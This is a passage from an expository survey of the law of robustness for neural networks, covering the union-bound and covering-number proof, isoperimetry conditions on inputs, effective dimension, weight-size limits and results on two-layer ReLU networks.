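Training chooses f after seeing the data, so the probability for a function fixed in advance does not apply to it directly. A class of N functions offers N chances of a lucky fit. The union bound limits their combined probability: if each function fits with probability at most q, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N·q. With q = exp(−nd/L²), this gives

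N·exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

If L is much smaller than √(nd/log N), the exponent is a large negative number, and almost certainly no function in the class fits the data. Fitting the data with one of N functions therefore requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/log N).

Only the probability that a particular function follows the noise has to be multiplied by N. The averages of zᵢ, zᵢ² and zᵢg(xᵢ) do not involve f, so if they are close to their expected values, they are close for every function in the class. Peter stresses that the proof depends on counting their failure probabilities only once. This is why the number of examples the theorem requires depends on ε and δ but not on p.

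Without the smoothness assumption, the same calculation recovers the classical count. Any given function, however steep, matches n coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so a class that fits them needs log N of at least about 0.7n. A fit with Lipschitz constant L needs log N of about nd/L², which is larger as long as L is below √d. Wu and colleagues observed that fitting to ε below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, however steep the function is. Peter proves a version with explicit constants. If p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ) is at most nε²/1,024, then with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−nε²/2,048) no function in the class fits the data to ε below the noise level. The law of robustness then holds vacuously because there is no such fit, so it is informative only when p is between about nε² and nd.

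### Counting the functions with p parameters

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so the union bound does not apply directly. But many of these functions are almost identical, so it is enough to check one from each group of near-copies. A net is a set of functions such that every function in the class is close to at least one function in the set, and the covering number is the size of the smallest net.

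Peter builds the net in parameter space. He picks parameter settings at least ε/(16J) apart until no more fit in. Every setting then lies within ε/(16J) of one that he picked, so by the definition of J the two functions differ by at most ε/16 at every input. To count the settings, put a ball of radius ε/(32J) around each. These balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius W + ε/(32J). In p dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the p-th power of its radius. Comparing volumes shows that the number of settings is at most

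N = (48WJ/ε)^p, so log N = p·log(48WJ/ε).

If W and J are both 1,000 and ε = 0.1, log N is about 20p. Raising W and J to a million increases it to about 34p. So log N is of order p as long as W and J do not grow too fast. Bounding N is the only step that uses the condition on the parameters. If W were infinite, the volume argument would give no limit on N.

A cruder way to see that log N is of order p is to count the parameter settings a computer can store. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, p parameters have at most 2^(32p) settings, so the class is already finite and log N is at most about 22p.

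Replacing a function with its neighbour in the net must preserve both the good fit and the small Lipschitz constant. Errors are at most 2 in size after clipping, so shifting the outputs by ε/16 raises the mean squared error by at most ε/2, and the neighbour's error is still at least ε/2 below the noise level. The Lipschitz constant can change much more, because two functions can lie within ε/16 of each other everywhere while one is flat and the other has tiny, steep ripples. The net therefore includes only parameter settings whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L, so if a smooth function in the class fits the data, its neighbour in the net is smooth too.

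To finish the proof, Peter defines Q = p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ) and sets L = (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)). With this L, each function in the net follows the noise with probability at most exp(−11Q). The net has fewer than exp(Q) functions, so the probability that any of them follows it is below exp(−10Q). Adding the probabilities of the few failure events that do not depend on f gives a total failure probability of at most δ.

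Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier result that leads to the same number, nd. If a class of functions can robustly fit every labelling of every set of n well-separated inputs, then its VC dimension is at least of order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of two labels. The earlier result assumes robust fits for all such data sets, whereas the law of robustness assumes only that the class contains a smooth fit for one random data set.

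### Why the labels must contain noise

The conclusion is false without label noise. Suppose the inputs lie on the sphere of radius 1 and the label is the first coordinate, y = x₁. The linear function f(x) = x₁ fits every example and has Lipschitz constant 1. The class of linear functions has p = d parameters, so the formula √(nd/p) would give √n. For 10,000 examples that is 100, a hundred times the true constant.

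The theorem does not contradict this, because with σ² = 0 no function can have a training error of σ² − ε. With clean labels, the proof would fail where it bounds the probability that a function chosen in advance fits the data. Nothing prevents the class from containing g, which fits with certainty, even if it is the only function in the class. Noise rules this out because it adds a random quantity to each label that cannot be predicted from the input. To fit n such quantities, a class has to contain enough different functions for one of them to match by chance, and smooth functions match so rarely that it must contain far more of them.

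Some label noise is a realistic assumption. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If errors occurred at random at that rate in a two-class problem with labels ±1, σ² would be about 0.13. For an interpolating network, the factor ε/σ would then be about 0.36, so the lower bound would be roughly a third of its value for coin-toss labels.

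The theorem applies only below the noise level, so one could avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error has fallen to σ², as Bubeck and Sellke note. They also believe that versions of the law may hold for clean labels. Proving one would require showing that the learning algorithm fails to find the exactly right function, since the function class may contain it.

### Smooth fits that nearly reach the bound

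A lower bound is of most interest if something comes close to it. At the smooth end of the curve, the tents described earlier do, with their n(d + 1) parameters. Bubeck and colleagues give a two-layer ReLU version with one neuron per example:

f(x) = Σ 10·yᵢ·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9).

The product xᵢ·x is the cosine of the angle between the training input xᵢ and the new input x. When x = xᵢ, the cosine is 1 and neuron i contributes 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ = yᵢ. The neuron contributes nothing when the angle exceeds about 26 degrees. Since random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, no two neurons are active at the same point, and the Lipschitz constant on the sphere is at most 10.

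A network with fewer parameters can still use the bumps if it stores less about each centre. Bubeck and Sellke choose a subspace of p/n dimensions before seeing the data and project every input onto it. Each centre then takes p/n numbers to describe, so n centres take p. The squared distance between two random inputs is spread about evenly over d directions, and the subspace keeps p/n of them, so the projection shrinks distances to about √(p/(nd)) of their original size. The bumps have to be narrower by the same factor to avoid overlapping, but each still has to rise to its label, so their slopes grow to order √(nd/p), which matches the lower bound.

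In the example with n = 10,000 and d = 100, a network with 400,000 parameters can use only 40 dimensions, which makes the bumps about 1.6 times as steep as in the full space. The construction fails at p = n, where only one dimension is left. All 10,000 inputs then lie along a line, and coin-toss labels force a slope of at least about n/2 = 5,000, whereas the formula √(nd/p) gives 10. To keep every pair of projected inputs apart, p/n must be at least some multiple of log n. Bubeck and Sellke therefore claim the whole curve only for p between order n, up to logarithmic factors, and nd.

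A harder version of the problem counts neurons instead of parameters. Projected bumps do not help there, because they still take one neuron per example. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with a suitable activation function, two-layer networks can reach a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k) for every number of neurons k between about n/d and n. Their construction for ReLU networks puts examples with the same label into groups of m = n/k and uses one neuron per group. For each group, they take the shortest vector w for which w·x = 1 at all m inputs, which has length at most √(2m). The neuron 2·ReLU(w·x − 1/2) then equals 1 on its own group and 0 on all other inputs, because those inputs are nearly at right angles to w.

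Each of these neurons has a slope of order √m, as the conjecture requires. But several can be active at the same point, where their slopes combine, so Bubeck and colleagues could only guarantee a Lipschitz constant of order m·log d. With 25 examples per neuron, √m is 5, while m is 25 before it is multiplied by log d.

At the other end of the range, with about n/d neurons, they came close to √(n/k) by a different method that uses powers instead of the ReLU. The simplest case is

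f(x) = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)².

At the training input xⱼ, the term for j equals yⱼ. The other terms are of order 1/d each and have random signs, so their sum is small as long as n is well below d². Although the formula has n terms, d neurons are enough to compute it, because it is a quadratic expression in the d coordinates of x and any such expression is a weighted sum of d squares, one for each eigenvector of a symmetric matrix. When n is close to d², up to logarithms, this is about n/d neurons, and the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/k), here about √d. The fit is only approximate, and the method requires n to be close to an even power of d.

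### A necessary condition on the training fit

The bumps show that some class of functions with about nd parameters contains a smooth fit, but other classes of that size may contain none. For example, polynomials in x₁ alone can interpolate 10,000 random inputs on the sphere if they have at least 10,000 coefficients. However, they use only each input's position on a line, so every fit to coin-toss labels again has a slope of at least about 5,000 somewhere, even with ten billion coefficients. Wu and colleagues call overparameterisation "only a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a smooth fit.

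A class that contains a smooth fit usually contains steep fits too. Adding a spike of height 1 and half-width 0.00001 to the tents, well away from the training inputs, leaves the fit perfect but raises the Lipschitz constant to about 100,000. The spike needs only about d extra parameters. The law of robustness gives no reason to expect training to produce the tents without the spike.

The law's premises and conclusion also don't involve test error, only the error on the n training examples and the steepest slope anywhere. The tents use nearly as few parameters as the law allows, yet they are useless for prediction. Suppose the correct label is the sign of x₁ and an annotator flips 10% of the training labels. A new input on a high-dimensional sphere is almost certainly more than 1/2 away from every training input, so the tents output zero there. Their mean squared error on new examples is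 therefore 1, the same as for a function that is zero everywhere, whereas g achieves 0.36.

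## What the inputs must look like

Isoperimetry, which gives the law of robustness its factor of d, is a condition on the inputs alone, whatever their labels. In symbols, c-isoperimetry means that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant at most L satisfies, for every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where m is the mean of f. A smaller c means that smooth functions stay closer to their means. The value of c depends on the units. Doubling every input lets functions with the same Lipschitz constant vary twice as much, which makes c four times as large. To call c "of order 1" therefore only makes sense once one has fixed a scale, and the usual choice gives the inputs a typical length of about 1.

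Isoperimetry is named after the problem of finding the shape with the least boundary for a given volume. On the sphere of radius 1, the solution explains why a smooth function f, with Lipschitz constant L, is almost constant. Let A be the set of points where f is at or below its median, which covers at least half the sphere. Among all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest share of points within a distance r of it. The points further than r from a hemisphere form a cap, which in d dimensions covers at most about exp(−dr²/2) of the sphere. So at most that share of the sphere lies further than r from A. Everywhere else, f is at most Lr above its median.

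The same argument applies to values below the median. For d = 1,000 and r = 0.2, exp(−dr²/2) is about two billionths. A function with L = 1 therefore stays within 0.2 of its median on all but about four billionths of the sphere, although its highest and lowest values may differ by 2.

### Distributions that qualify

Bubeck and Sellke and Peter give the following examples with c of order 1:

- Gaussians with variance 1/d in each coordinate.
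- The uniform distribution on a sphere or a solid cube, scaled to diameter 1.
- The sum of such a Gaussian and an independent random vector of small length.
- Strongly log-concave distributions, whose density is exp(−V(x)) for a function V that curves upwards in every direction, at a rate of at least order d.
- The uniform distribution on a curved surface of m dimensions (a manifold) whose Ricci curvature is at least of order m, with m in place of d. Positive Ricci curvature means that neighbouring shortest paths bend towards each other, as meridians do on a globe.

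Smooth distortions preserve the property. If a map with Lipschitz constant L₀ turns one distribution into another, c grows by a factor of at most L₀², because a function with Lipschitz constant L on the new inputs has constant at most L·L₀ when treated as a function of the old ones.

Independent coordinates are not enough to guarantee that every Lipschitz function of the input has tails as thin as a Gaussian's. Suppose the input has d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each following a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, with variance 1/d. The function f(x) = x₁ then has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as for Gaussian coordinates with that variance. But the probability that |f(x)| exceeds 0.1 is about 1 in 1.4 million, compared with about 10⁻²³ in the Gaussian case.

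Separate clusters also violate the condition. Suppose the inputs are split evenly between two small clusters a distance of 1 apart. The distance to the first cluster has L = 1, and it is about 0 on half the inputs and about 1 on the rest. It always differs from its mean by about 1/2, so the right-hand side of the isoperimetry bound at t = 1/2 must be at least 1, which requires c to be at least about d/5.5. With such a c, the lower bound √(nd/(cp)) no longer grows with d.

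The mixtures of k components that Bubeck and Sellke allow for such cases need a larger sample, with

nε² ≥ 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ),

where ε is the margin below the noise level and δ the failure probability. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single component needs about 67,000 examples, ten components need about 900,000, and a thousand need about 136 million. Some limit on k is unavoidable. A smooth function can take a different value on each well-separated cluster, so with nearly as many clusters as examples it could fit the noise through those values alone. Without a limit the condition would also be empty, since any finite collection of inputs is a mixture of single points, and every function is constant on a single point.

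### Effective dimension

The only property of the inputs that the proof uses is the concentration bound, which contains d and c only as the ratio d/c. The d in the law therefore need not be the number of coordinates. Peter observes that his theorems hold on any space with a distance and a probability distribution, where d is a parameter of the concentration assumption. The effective dimension is the value of d for which the data satisfy the bound with c of order 1.

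For example, suppose that images of 784 pixels all lie on a sphere of radius 1 inside a 20-dimensional subspace. Smooth functions on these images vary as they would on any sphere in 20 dimensions, so the effective dimension is about 20, and a smooth fit needs about 20n parameters instead of 784n. The tents described earlier achieve this if they store each centre as its 20 coordinates within the subspace. Adding blank pixels to every image does not change the distances between images, so the effective dimension stays the same.

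How much a function varies depends on the size of the input space as well as its dimension. On a sphere of radius r, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies as much as one with constant rL on the sphere of radius 1. The exponent becomes −dt²/(2cr²L²), which is the original bound with d/r² in place of d. A 20-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 thus has an effective dimension of about 2,000. Ricci curvature combines size and dimension, since it equals (m − 1)/r² on an m-dimensional sphere of radius r.

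For a single sphere, changing the radius is only a change of units. Shrinking the inputs tenfold makes every slope ten times as steep, and the fit with the least possible slope still takes about nd parameters. In a mixture, the radius of the components matters. Suppose the cats fill a ball of radius 0.1, the dogs fill another, and the centres are 1 apart. A function that separates cats from dogs needs a slope of only about 2. But if some cats have the wrong label, a function that fits every label exactly has to change by 2 within a ball 0.2 across, so its slope is at least 10 however many parameters it has. Bubeck and Sellke therefore expect the scale of the components to matter for real data. An estimate of how many directions the data vary in, such as the figures of 10 to 40 that they cite for image datasets, does not account for this scale.

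### Any bounded inputs

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. With W and J for the size and sensitivity of the parameters, as before, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class that fits to ε below the noise level has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/32)·√( n / (p·log(36WJ/ε) + log(2/δ)) ),

once n is large enough for the given ε and δ. Up to constants and logarithms this is ε√(n/p).

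Two points in the ball are at most 2 apart, so f never differs from its mean by more than 2L. From this limit and Azuma's inequality, a standard result on bounded random changes, Wu and colleagues obtain

P(|f(x) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(8L²)).

This has the form of the isoperimetry bound with d/c = 1/4. The rest of the proof is that of Bubeck and Sellke.

The result is weaker than it looks, because any fit below the noise level takes about nε² parameters, up to logarithms. In Peter's version of this minimum, a fit is very unlikely to exist unless

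Q = p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

exceeds nε²/1,024. Then √(n/Q) is below 32/ε, and (ε/32)·√(n/Q) is below 1. The logarithms of Wu and colleagues differ slightly from those in Q, but for large p this moves the limit by only a few per cent. Wherever a fit exists, then, their lower bound never rises much above 1.

For overparameterised models, where p exceeds n, the theorem's lower bound on L is weaker than one that can be proved without a union bound. In the proof of the law, the average product of the noise and f(x) − m must be at least ε/8. The noise is at most 2 in size and f(x) − m at most 2L, so 4L is at least ε/8 and L is at least ε/32. The theorem gives less than ε/32 for these models because its square root is below 1. It is informative only for p between about nε² and n, where its bound falls from about 1 to about ε as p grows.

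The bound Wu and colleagues prove is smaller by a factor of √d than the one Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured, which is √(n/k) for k neurons, or √(nd/p) for p parameters. But they also present their bound as tight, and as a proof of the conjecture for weights of limited size. The networks they cite as evidence of tightness have a Lipschitz constant that depends on n/k, as the conjectured bound does.

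They conclude that strong overparameterisation, with p of order nd, may not be necessary on a general distribution, and that p of order n "may also be enough". The first claim is right when the data have a low effective dimension, as the images in a 20-dimensional subspace show. The second does not follow from their theorem, because a weak lower bound allows a smooth fit with n parameters but doesn't prove that one exists. The law of robustness rules out such a fit for inputs that satisfy isoperimetry in many dimensions.

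In support, they cite networks with a million parameters that robustly fit the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, and networks with 10 to 100 million that do the same for the roughly 10 million of ImageNet. That is 20 parameters per image for CIFAR-10 and between 1 and 10 for ImageNet. But robustness to small changes near the training images is a weaker property than a small global Lipschitz constant, so these networks do not show how many parameters a smooth fit needs. The same objection applies to the advice that Wu and colleagues derive, which is to choose a model with about as many parameters as there are examples, or slightly more.

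### Crowded inputs

A second theorem of Wu and colleagues puts no condition on the parameters, and there can be infinitely many of them. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 in at least three dimensions, every function that fits the data to ε below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order εn^(1/d).

A ball can hold only about (1/s)^d points that are at least s apart, so among n points some must lie within about n^(−1/d) of each other. Their labels contain independent noise, and a function that fits the noise has to change over that distance. In one dimension the distance is about 1/n, which gives the slope of order n found earlier for points on a line.

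The proof compares a function's training error with its error on new data. No function has a mean squared error below σ² on new data, so a function with a training error of σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε between the two. Statistical learning theory bounds this gap by the Rademacher complexity of the function class, which measures how closely some function in the class can match n random signs. The next step is to bound this complexity for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L.

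Wu and colleagues count how many functions are needed to approximate the whole class to within u. They cover the ball with patches of radius u/(2L), on each of which a function differs from its value at the centre by at most u/2. Given the approximate value on one patch, the value on the next has only two choices, a small step up or a small step down. With N patches, about 2^N functions are enough, and N is of order (L/u)^d. A standard integral over all scales u converts this count into a complexity of order L/n^(1/d). Since the gap is at least ε, L must be at least of order εn^(1/d).

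In general, this can be improved by at most a constant factor. Wu and colleagues point out that the ball can hold n points that are all at least n^(−1/d) apart. Labels between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so a Lipschitz constant of 2n^(1/d) is enough to fit them.

The bound is small for realistic data. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels, so n^(1/d) is about 1.01. If the images effectively filled a ball in 15 dimensions, n^(1/d) would be about 2.1. With its constants included, the theorem gives only about 0.002 in 15 dimensions for ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. Even without the constants, a bound of 10 requires 10^d examples, which is 10¹⁵ for d = 15.

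Wu and colleagues call this effect a curse of big data. They suggest that practitioners with very large, low-dimensional datasets might use fewer examples or add coordinates that spread the inputs out. The new coordinates would have to differ between nearby examples, because blank coordinates don't move them apart. The theorem supports these measures only when n is exponentially large in d.

### Weaker conditions that keep the factor of d

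Between isoperimetry and no condition at all lie distributions with somewhat heavier tails. A distribution satisfies c-exponential concentration if

P(|f(x) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−√d·t/(√c·L))

for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant at most L. The exponent now grows in proportion to t instead of t². The product of Laplace distributions qualifies. More generally, so does any distribution with a suitable Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function to a fixed multiple of its mean squared slope divided by d.

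Bubeck and Sellke remarked that under a Poincaré inequality their method would give a lower bound of order n√d/p. For p above n, this is smaller than √(nd/p) by a factor of √(p/n), and it reaches 1 at n√d parameters instead of nd. Peter recovers the full bound,

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)),

under two conditions. The first, nε² ≥ 4,096·log(16/δ), is the same as in his version of the original law. The second limits the capacity of the model: Q must be at most 61n.

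The second condition severely limits the number of parameters. Since W and J are at least 1 and ε is at most 1, the logarithm that multiplies p in Q is at least 3.9, so the model can have at most about 16 parameters per example. With W = J = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it can have only about three. Within this limit, the theorem shows that the slope of any fit grows as √d. The limit excludes values of p near nd, so the theorem does not show that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. Above the limit, only the weaker bound n√d/p applies.

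The limit comes from how heavy-tailed terms add up. A function can follow the noise only if the sum of the products of the noise and the function's deviations from its mean is large. The probability that this sum exceeds s falls exponentially in s² up to some threshold, as in the Gaussian case. Above the threshold, a large sum is most likely caused by very large individual deviations, and the probability falls exponentially only in s. If the net contains too many functions, this slower decay is not enough to offset their number.

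Peter proves that some limit of this kind is necessary. He takes a number of functions exponential in n, and Laplace inputs with a separate coordinate for each function. With high probability, one of these functions fits the labels to exactly ε below the noise level and has a Lipschitz constant below the theorem's bound. In this example Q is more than 268 million times n, so the true limit may be far above 61n.

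The main application is to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. They include Gaussians, products of Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body. If no direction has a variance above κ/d, Peter shows that c is at most of order κ·log d, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of √(log d). The logarithm comes from Klartag's 2023 bound in convex geometry. It could be removed if the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture is true, which says that a flat cut has nearly the smallest boundary of any cut that halves a log-concave distribution. For products of one-dimensional log-concave distributions and for uniform distributions on balls and ellipsoids, the bound on c already holds without the logarithm.

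Peter's second extension concerns mixtures whose components have different constants. Bubeck and Sellke require one c for all components, which must be the largest, c_max. Peter replaces it with the average c̄, weighted by how often each component occurs. If 99% of the inputs come from a component with c = 1 and 1% from one with c = 100, the average is 1.99 instead of 100, so the lower bound on L is about seven times as large. This improvement is possible because the typical squared size of the sum depends on the total of the individual constants once the component of each input is fixed.

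This theorem requires that the label depend only on the input and not on the component that produced it. For m components the sample must satisfy

nε² ≥ 4,096·m·log(16m/δ) and n ≥ ((c_max/c̄ − 1)/7)·log(8/δ).

The second condition ensures that the sample doesn't contain too many inputs from components with large constants. In the example, with δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the first condition requires about 66,000 examples and the second only 47.

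Peter also extends the result to inputs that are not independent, such as time series or data that an agent collects as it moves through an environment. He assumes that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the past only through the one before, and that their long-run distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry. Given all the inputs, the labels must be independent, and each must depend only on its own input. The lower bound on L is then the same as for independent data.

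The rate is unchanged because the noise remains independent once the inputs are fixed. Dependence matters only for whether the inputs are a representative sample. A number γ between 0 and 1, the pseudo-spectral gap, measures how quickly the chain forgets its past, and the conditions are

γnε² ≥ 8,192·log(16/δ) and Q ≤ nε√γ/2,709.

With the theorem's unoptimised constants, the limit on Q excludes every overparameterised model. Even for independent draws, where γ = 1, it allows only about one parameter for every 10,000 examples.

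### Image data

Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for images with a suitable effective dimension. They argue that isoperimetry holds in many irregular situations, including on curved surfaces that are hard to describe in coordinates, and that images probably lie near such a surface. They prove the law for surfaces with sufficient positive curvature but do not test whether images lie near one. Wu and colleagues motivate their theorems by the possibility that real data violate isoperimetry.

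A single smooth function can give an upper bound on the effective dimension. Isoperimetry implies that any function with L = 1 has a variance of at most 4c/d, so d/c is at most 4 divided by that variance. The function (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d has L = 1 and is proportional to an image's average brightness. Suppose that, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square brightness of a photograph is typically 0.5 and the average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1. After the photographs are scaled to a typical length of 1, the function has a standard deviation of 0.2. Then d/c is at most 4/0.04 = 100, however many pixels the photographs have.

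Dividing the photographs into components of similar brightness would remove this limit but would require a larger sample, and other smooth functions may still vary widely within each component. Confirming isoperimetry would require controlling the variation of all of them at once.

For artificially generated images, the way they are generated can guarantee a concentration bound. Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant L₀ turns k independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1/k, into an image. By the rule for smooth distortions, the images satisfy the concentration bound with k/L₀² in place of d/c. With k = 100 and L₀ = 2, for example, the effective dimension is at least 25. For a deep generator, L₀ may be large, and the computable upper bounds on it are often far larger still, so the guaranteed dimension may be very small.

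## What counts as a parameter: weight size, depth and sparsity

The law of robustness depends on p, the number of real parameters that describe a function. But a single real number with enough digits can pick any function from a list. For inputs on the sphere of radius 1, a finite list can contain a close copy of every function with values between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. If the functions on the list are numbered from 1 to N, a single parameter w can describe them all, with w = j giving function j and values between whole numbers blending the two neighbouring functions. The list contains near-copies of the tents around any well-separated training inputs, so this one-parameter class almost always contains a smooth fit. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the formula √(nd/p) with p = 1 would give a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 instead of 2.

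Bubeck and Sellke mention a family of this kind to show that the law holds only if the size of the parameters is limited. In their theorem p appears in the product p·log(60WJ/ε), where W is the range of the parameters and J is the most the output can change per unit change in the parameters. Here J is 2, because moving w by r changes the output by at most 2r. But W is about N, so the product is about log N. The law then requires only that log N be at least of order nd, which means that w needs on the order of nd digits.

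The bounded-weight condition requires W and J to grow at most polynomially in n and d, which limits the number of useful digits in each parameter to a constant multiple of log n or log d. A computer meets this limit automatically because it stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits.

### A three-layer network with one adjustable weight

A numbered list of functions is not a neural network, so Bubeck and Sellke also construct a three-layer network, with a single adjustable weight a, that violates the formula √(nd/p). The construction starts from the d planes x₁ = 0, …, x_d = 0, which cut the sphere into 2^d cells, one for each pattern of signs. If n is at most 2^d/100, most random inputs are alone in their cells. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells, and at least one matches the label of every input that is alone in its cell.

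Each assignment is discontinuous at the planes, so Bubeck and Sellke put a thin layer of half-width 1/(100·d^(3/2)) around every plane and let the function change sign continuously inside it. The slope is then at most of order d^(3/2). The layers cover at most a tenth of the sphere, so with high probability one of the functions matches at least three quarters of the labels. Halving its outputs gives a mean squared error of at most 0.75, which is below the noise level of 1 for coin-toss labels.

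Each of these functions can be written as a two-layer network with a custom activation function, because the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem expresses any continuous function of d variables through sums and continuous functions of one variable. Bubeck and Sellke combine the activation functions of all 2^(2^d) networks into one by placing them on separate stretches of the number line. Fixed thresholds keep each network on its own stretch, and the weight a switches one network on and the others off.

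With d = 50, n can be about 10¹³. The slope is at most about 35,000, while √(nd/p) with p = 1 is about 24 million. The full theorem still holds because a ranges up to 2^(2^d), whose logarithm is at least 69n. Bubeck and Sellke add that about n·2ⁿ randomly chosen assignments would be enough, instead of all 2^(2^d). Then a needs only slightly more than n binary digits, about one per label.

The activation function is artificial. It changes with d and must encode a doubly exponential number of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to describe it explicitly. The network also has more than 2^(2^d) neurons, but their other weights are fixed and so do not count towards p. The example proves that a law for all three-layer networks needs a limit on the weights, but not that ordinary networks could use huge weights in this way. Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks can.

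### The two-layer conjecture

For two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured a bound that puts no limit on the weights. Given n random inputs on the sphere with coin-toss labels, they expected every interpolating network with k neurons to have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), for any Lipschitz activation function. Bubeck and Sellke's later law left this conjecture open because it covers only bounded weights.

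Bubeck and colleagues proved three weaker statements. One replaces the Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' norms. Write the network as Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x), with output weights aᵢ, input weights wᵢ and an activation function ψ of slope at most 1. An earlier argument about random labels shows that Σ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ must be at least √n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is at most √k·‖a‖·‖W‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of output weights and ‖W‖ the spectral norm of the matrix of input weights. Hence

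‖a‖·‖W‖ ≥ √(n/k).

However, the product can be large while the function stays flat, as in the earlier example of two cancelling neurons, so it gives no lower bound on Lip(f).

Their bound on the Lipschitz constant itself uses the fact that k neurons respond to at most k directions in the input space. As with the projected bumps, keeping only those directions shrinks the distance between two random inputs, to about √(2k/d). If the two labels are +1 and −1, the output has to change by 2 over that distance. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least of order √(d/k), for any weights and even if every neuron has a different activation function. This matches the conjecture when n is close to d but is weaker when n is much larger. With 10,000 examples, 100 dimensions and 100 neurons, √(d/k) is 1, while the conjectured √(n/k) is 10.

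If the activation function is a polynomial of degree q, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/d^(q−1)). This agrees with the conjecture for networks with about d^(q−1) neurons. For k purely quadratic neurons, the lower bound is of order √(nd)/k, which is stronger than the conjecture when k is below d. With 1,000 examples, 100 dimensions and 25 neurons, this bound is 12.6 and the conjectured bound is 6.3, ignoring constants.

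Bubeck and colleagues also tested the conjecture on two-layer ReLU networks. They trained the networks on Gaussian inputs with coin-toss labels, kept those that reproduced all the labels, and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 new random points. Across 906 cases with between 100 and 2,000 examples, the slope grew roughly in proportion to √(n/k). In another experiment, they fixed n at 10,000 and varied d from 10 to 5,000. The slope hardly changed with one neuron per example, but rose in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons.

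Both results agree with the conjecture, but they are weak evidence for it. The conjecture concerns every set of weights that fits the data, and training finds only one. A search over random points may also miss the steepest part of a function. The experiments are better evidence that ordinary training can find fits about as smooth as the conjecture allows.

### Kinks that cannot cancel

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, claims a proof for ReLU networks, up to one logarithm. With inputs uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian in sufficiently many, and with enough examples, every network with k neurons that fits to ε below the noise level has

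Lip(f) ≥ c·ε·√( n / ((k + 1)·log(C(k + 1)nd/ε)) ).

Here c and C are fixed constants that Shmalo does not compute. The theorem also covers other activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces. A function with K pieces has K − 1 kinks, so a neuron that uses it counts as K − 1 ReLU neurons.

If the weights can have any size, no finite net covers the parameter settings. Shmalo covers the functions instead. A ReLU neuron a·ReLU(w·x + b) depends on fewer quantities than its weights suggest, because one can rewrite it as

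α·ReLU(u·x − t),

where u has length 1 and α = a‖w‖. Doubling w and b and halving a leaves α, u and t as they were. The neuron has a kink where u·x = t, which is a flat surface, or hyperplane, of d − 1 dimensions. If several neurons have the same hyperplane, one can merge them into one neuron and a linear function. For example, K·ReLU(x) − K·ReLU(x) simply disappears, however large K is. A neuron whose hyperplane misses the region of the inputs is linear or zero there, so it also reduces to a linear function.

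After this tidying, all remaining kinks lie on different hyperplanes. Choose one of them, with coefficient α. The other hyperplanes cross it only in sets of lower dimension, so it contains a point that lies on none of the others. Close to that point every other neuron is linear. Now move through the point at right angles to the hyperplane. If the slope is β before the kink, it is β + α after it. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, both slopes lie between −L and L, so

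|α| ≤ 2L.

Two large coefficients can still nearly cancel over most of the space, but not everywhere. For example, K·ReLU(x) − K·ReLU(x − 0.001) is constant on both sides of a strip of width 0.001 but has slope K inside it, so a small Lipschitz constant rules out a large K.

Shmalo derives similar limits for the linear part. Every function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L can therefore be described by about kd numbers of limited size, whatever its original weights were. The logarithm of the covering number is of order kd, up to logarithmic factors, so the net argument for the law holds.

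For inputs on a sphere, the limit becomes |α|·√(1 − t²) ≤ 2L, because only the function's values on the sphere matter. The argument fails on a circle because a line crosses it at only two points, which neurons on different lines can share. If four lines form a quadrilateral with its corners on the circle, the kinks of their neurons can cancel at every corner. Shmalo gives a four-neuron function of this type whose coefficients are arbitrarily large compared with its Lipschitz constant.

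The proof uses the number of neurons only to limit the number of distinct kinks. Shmalo therefore also proves a version in which the number of distinct kink hyperplanes, up to n, replaces k. A network with a million neurons whose kinks lie on only 100 hyperplanes has to be as steep as one with 100 neurons.

Shmalo trained networks on 192 random inputs in 24 dimensions, with labels set by coin toss, until the mean squared error fell below 0.5. He penalised large weights to find smooth fits.

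| Neurons k | Training error | Steepest slope found | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.152 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 0.136 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
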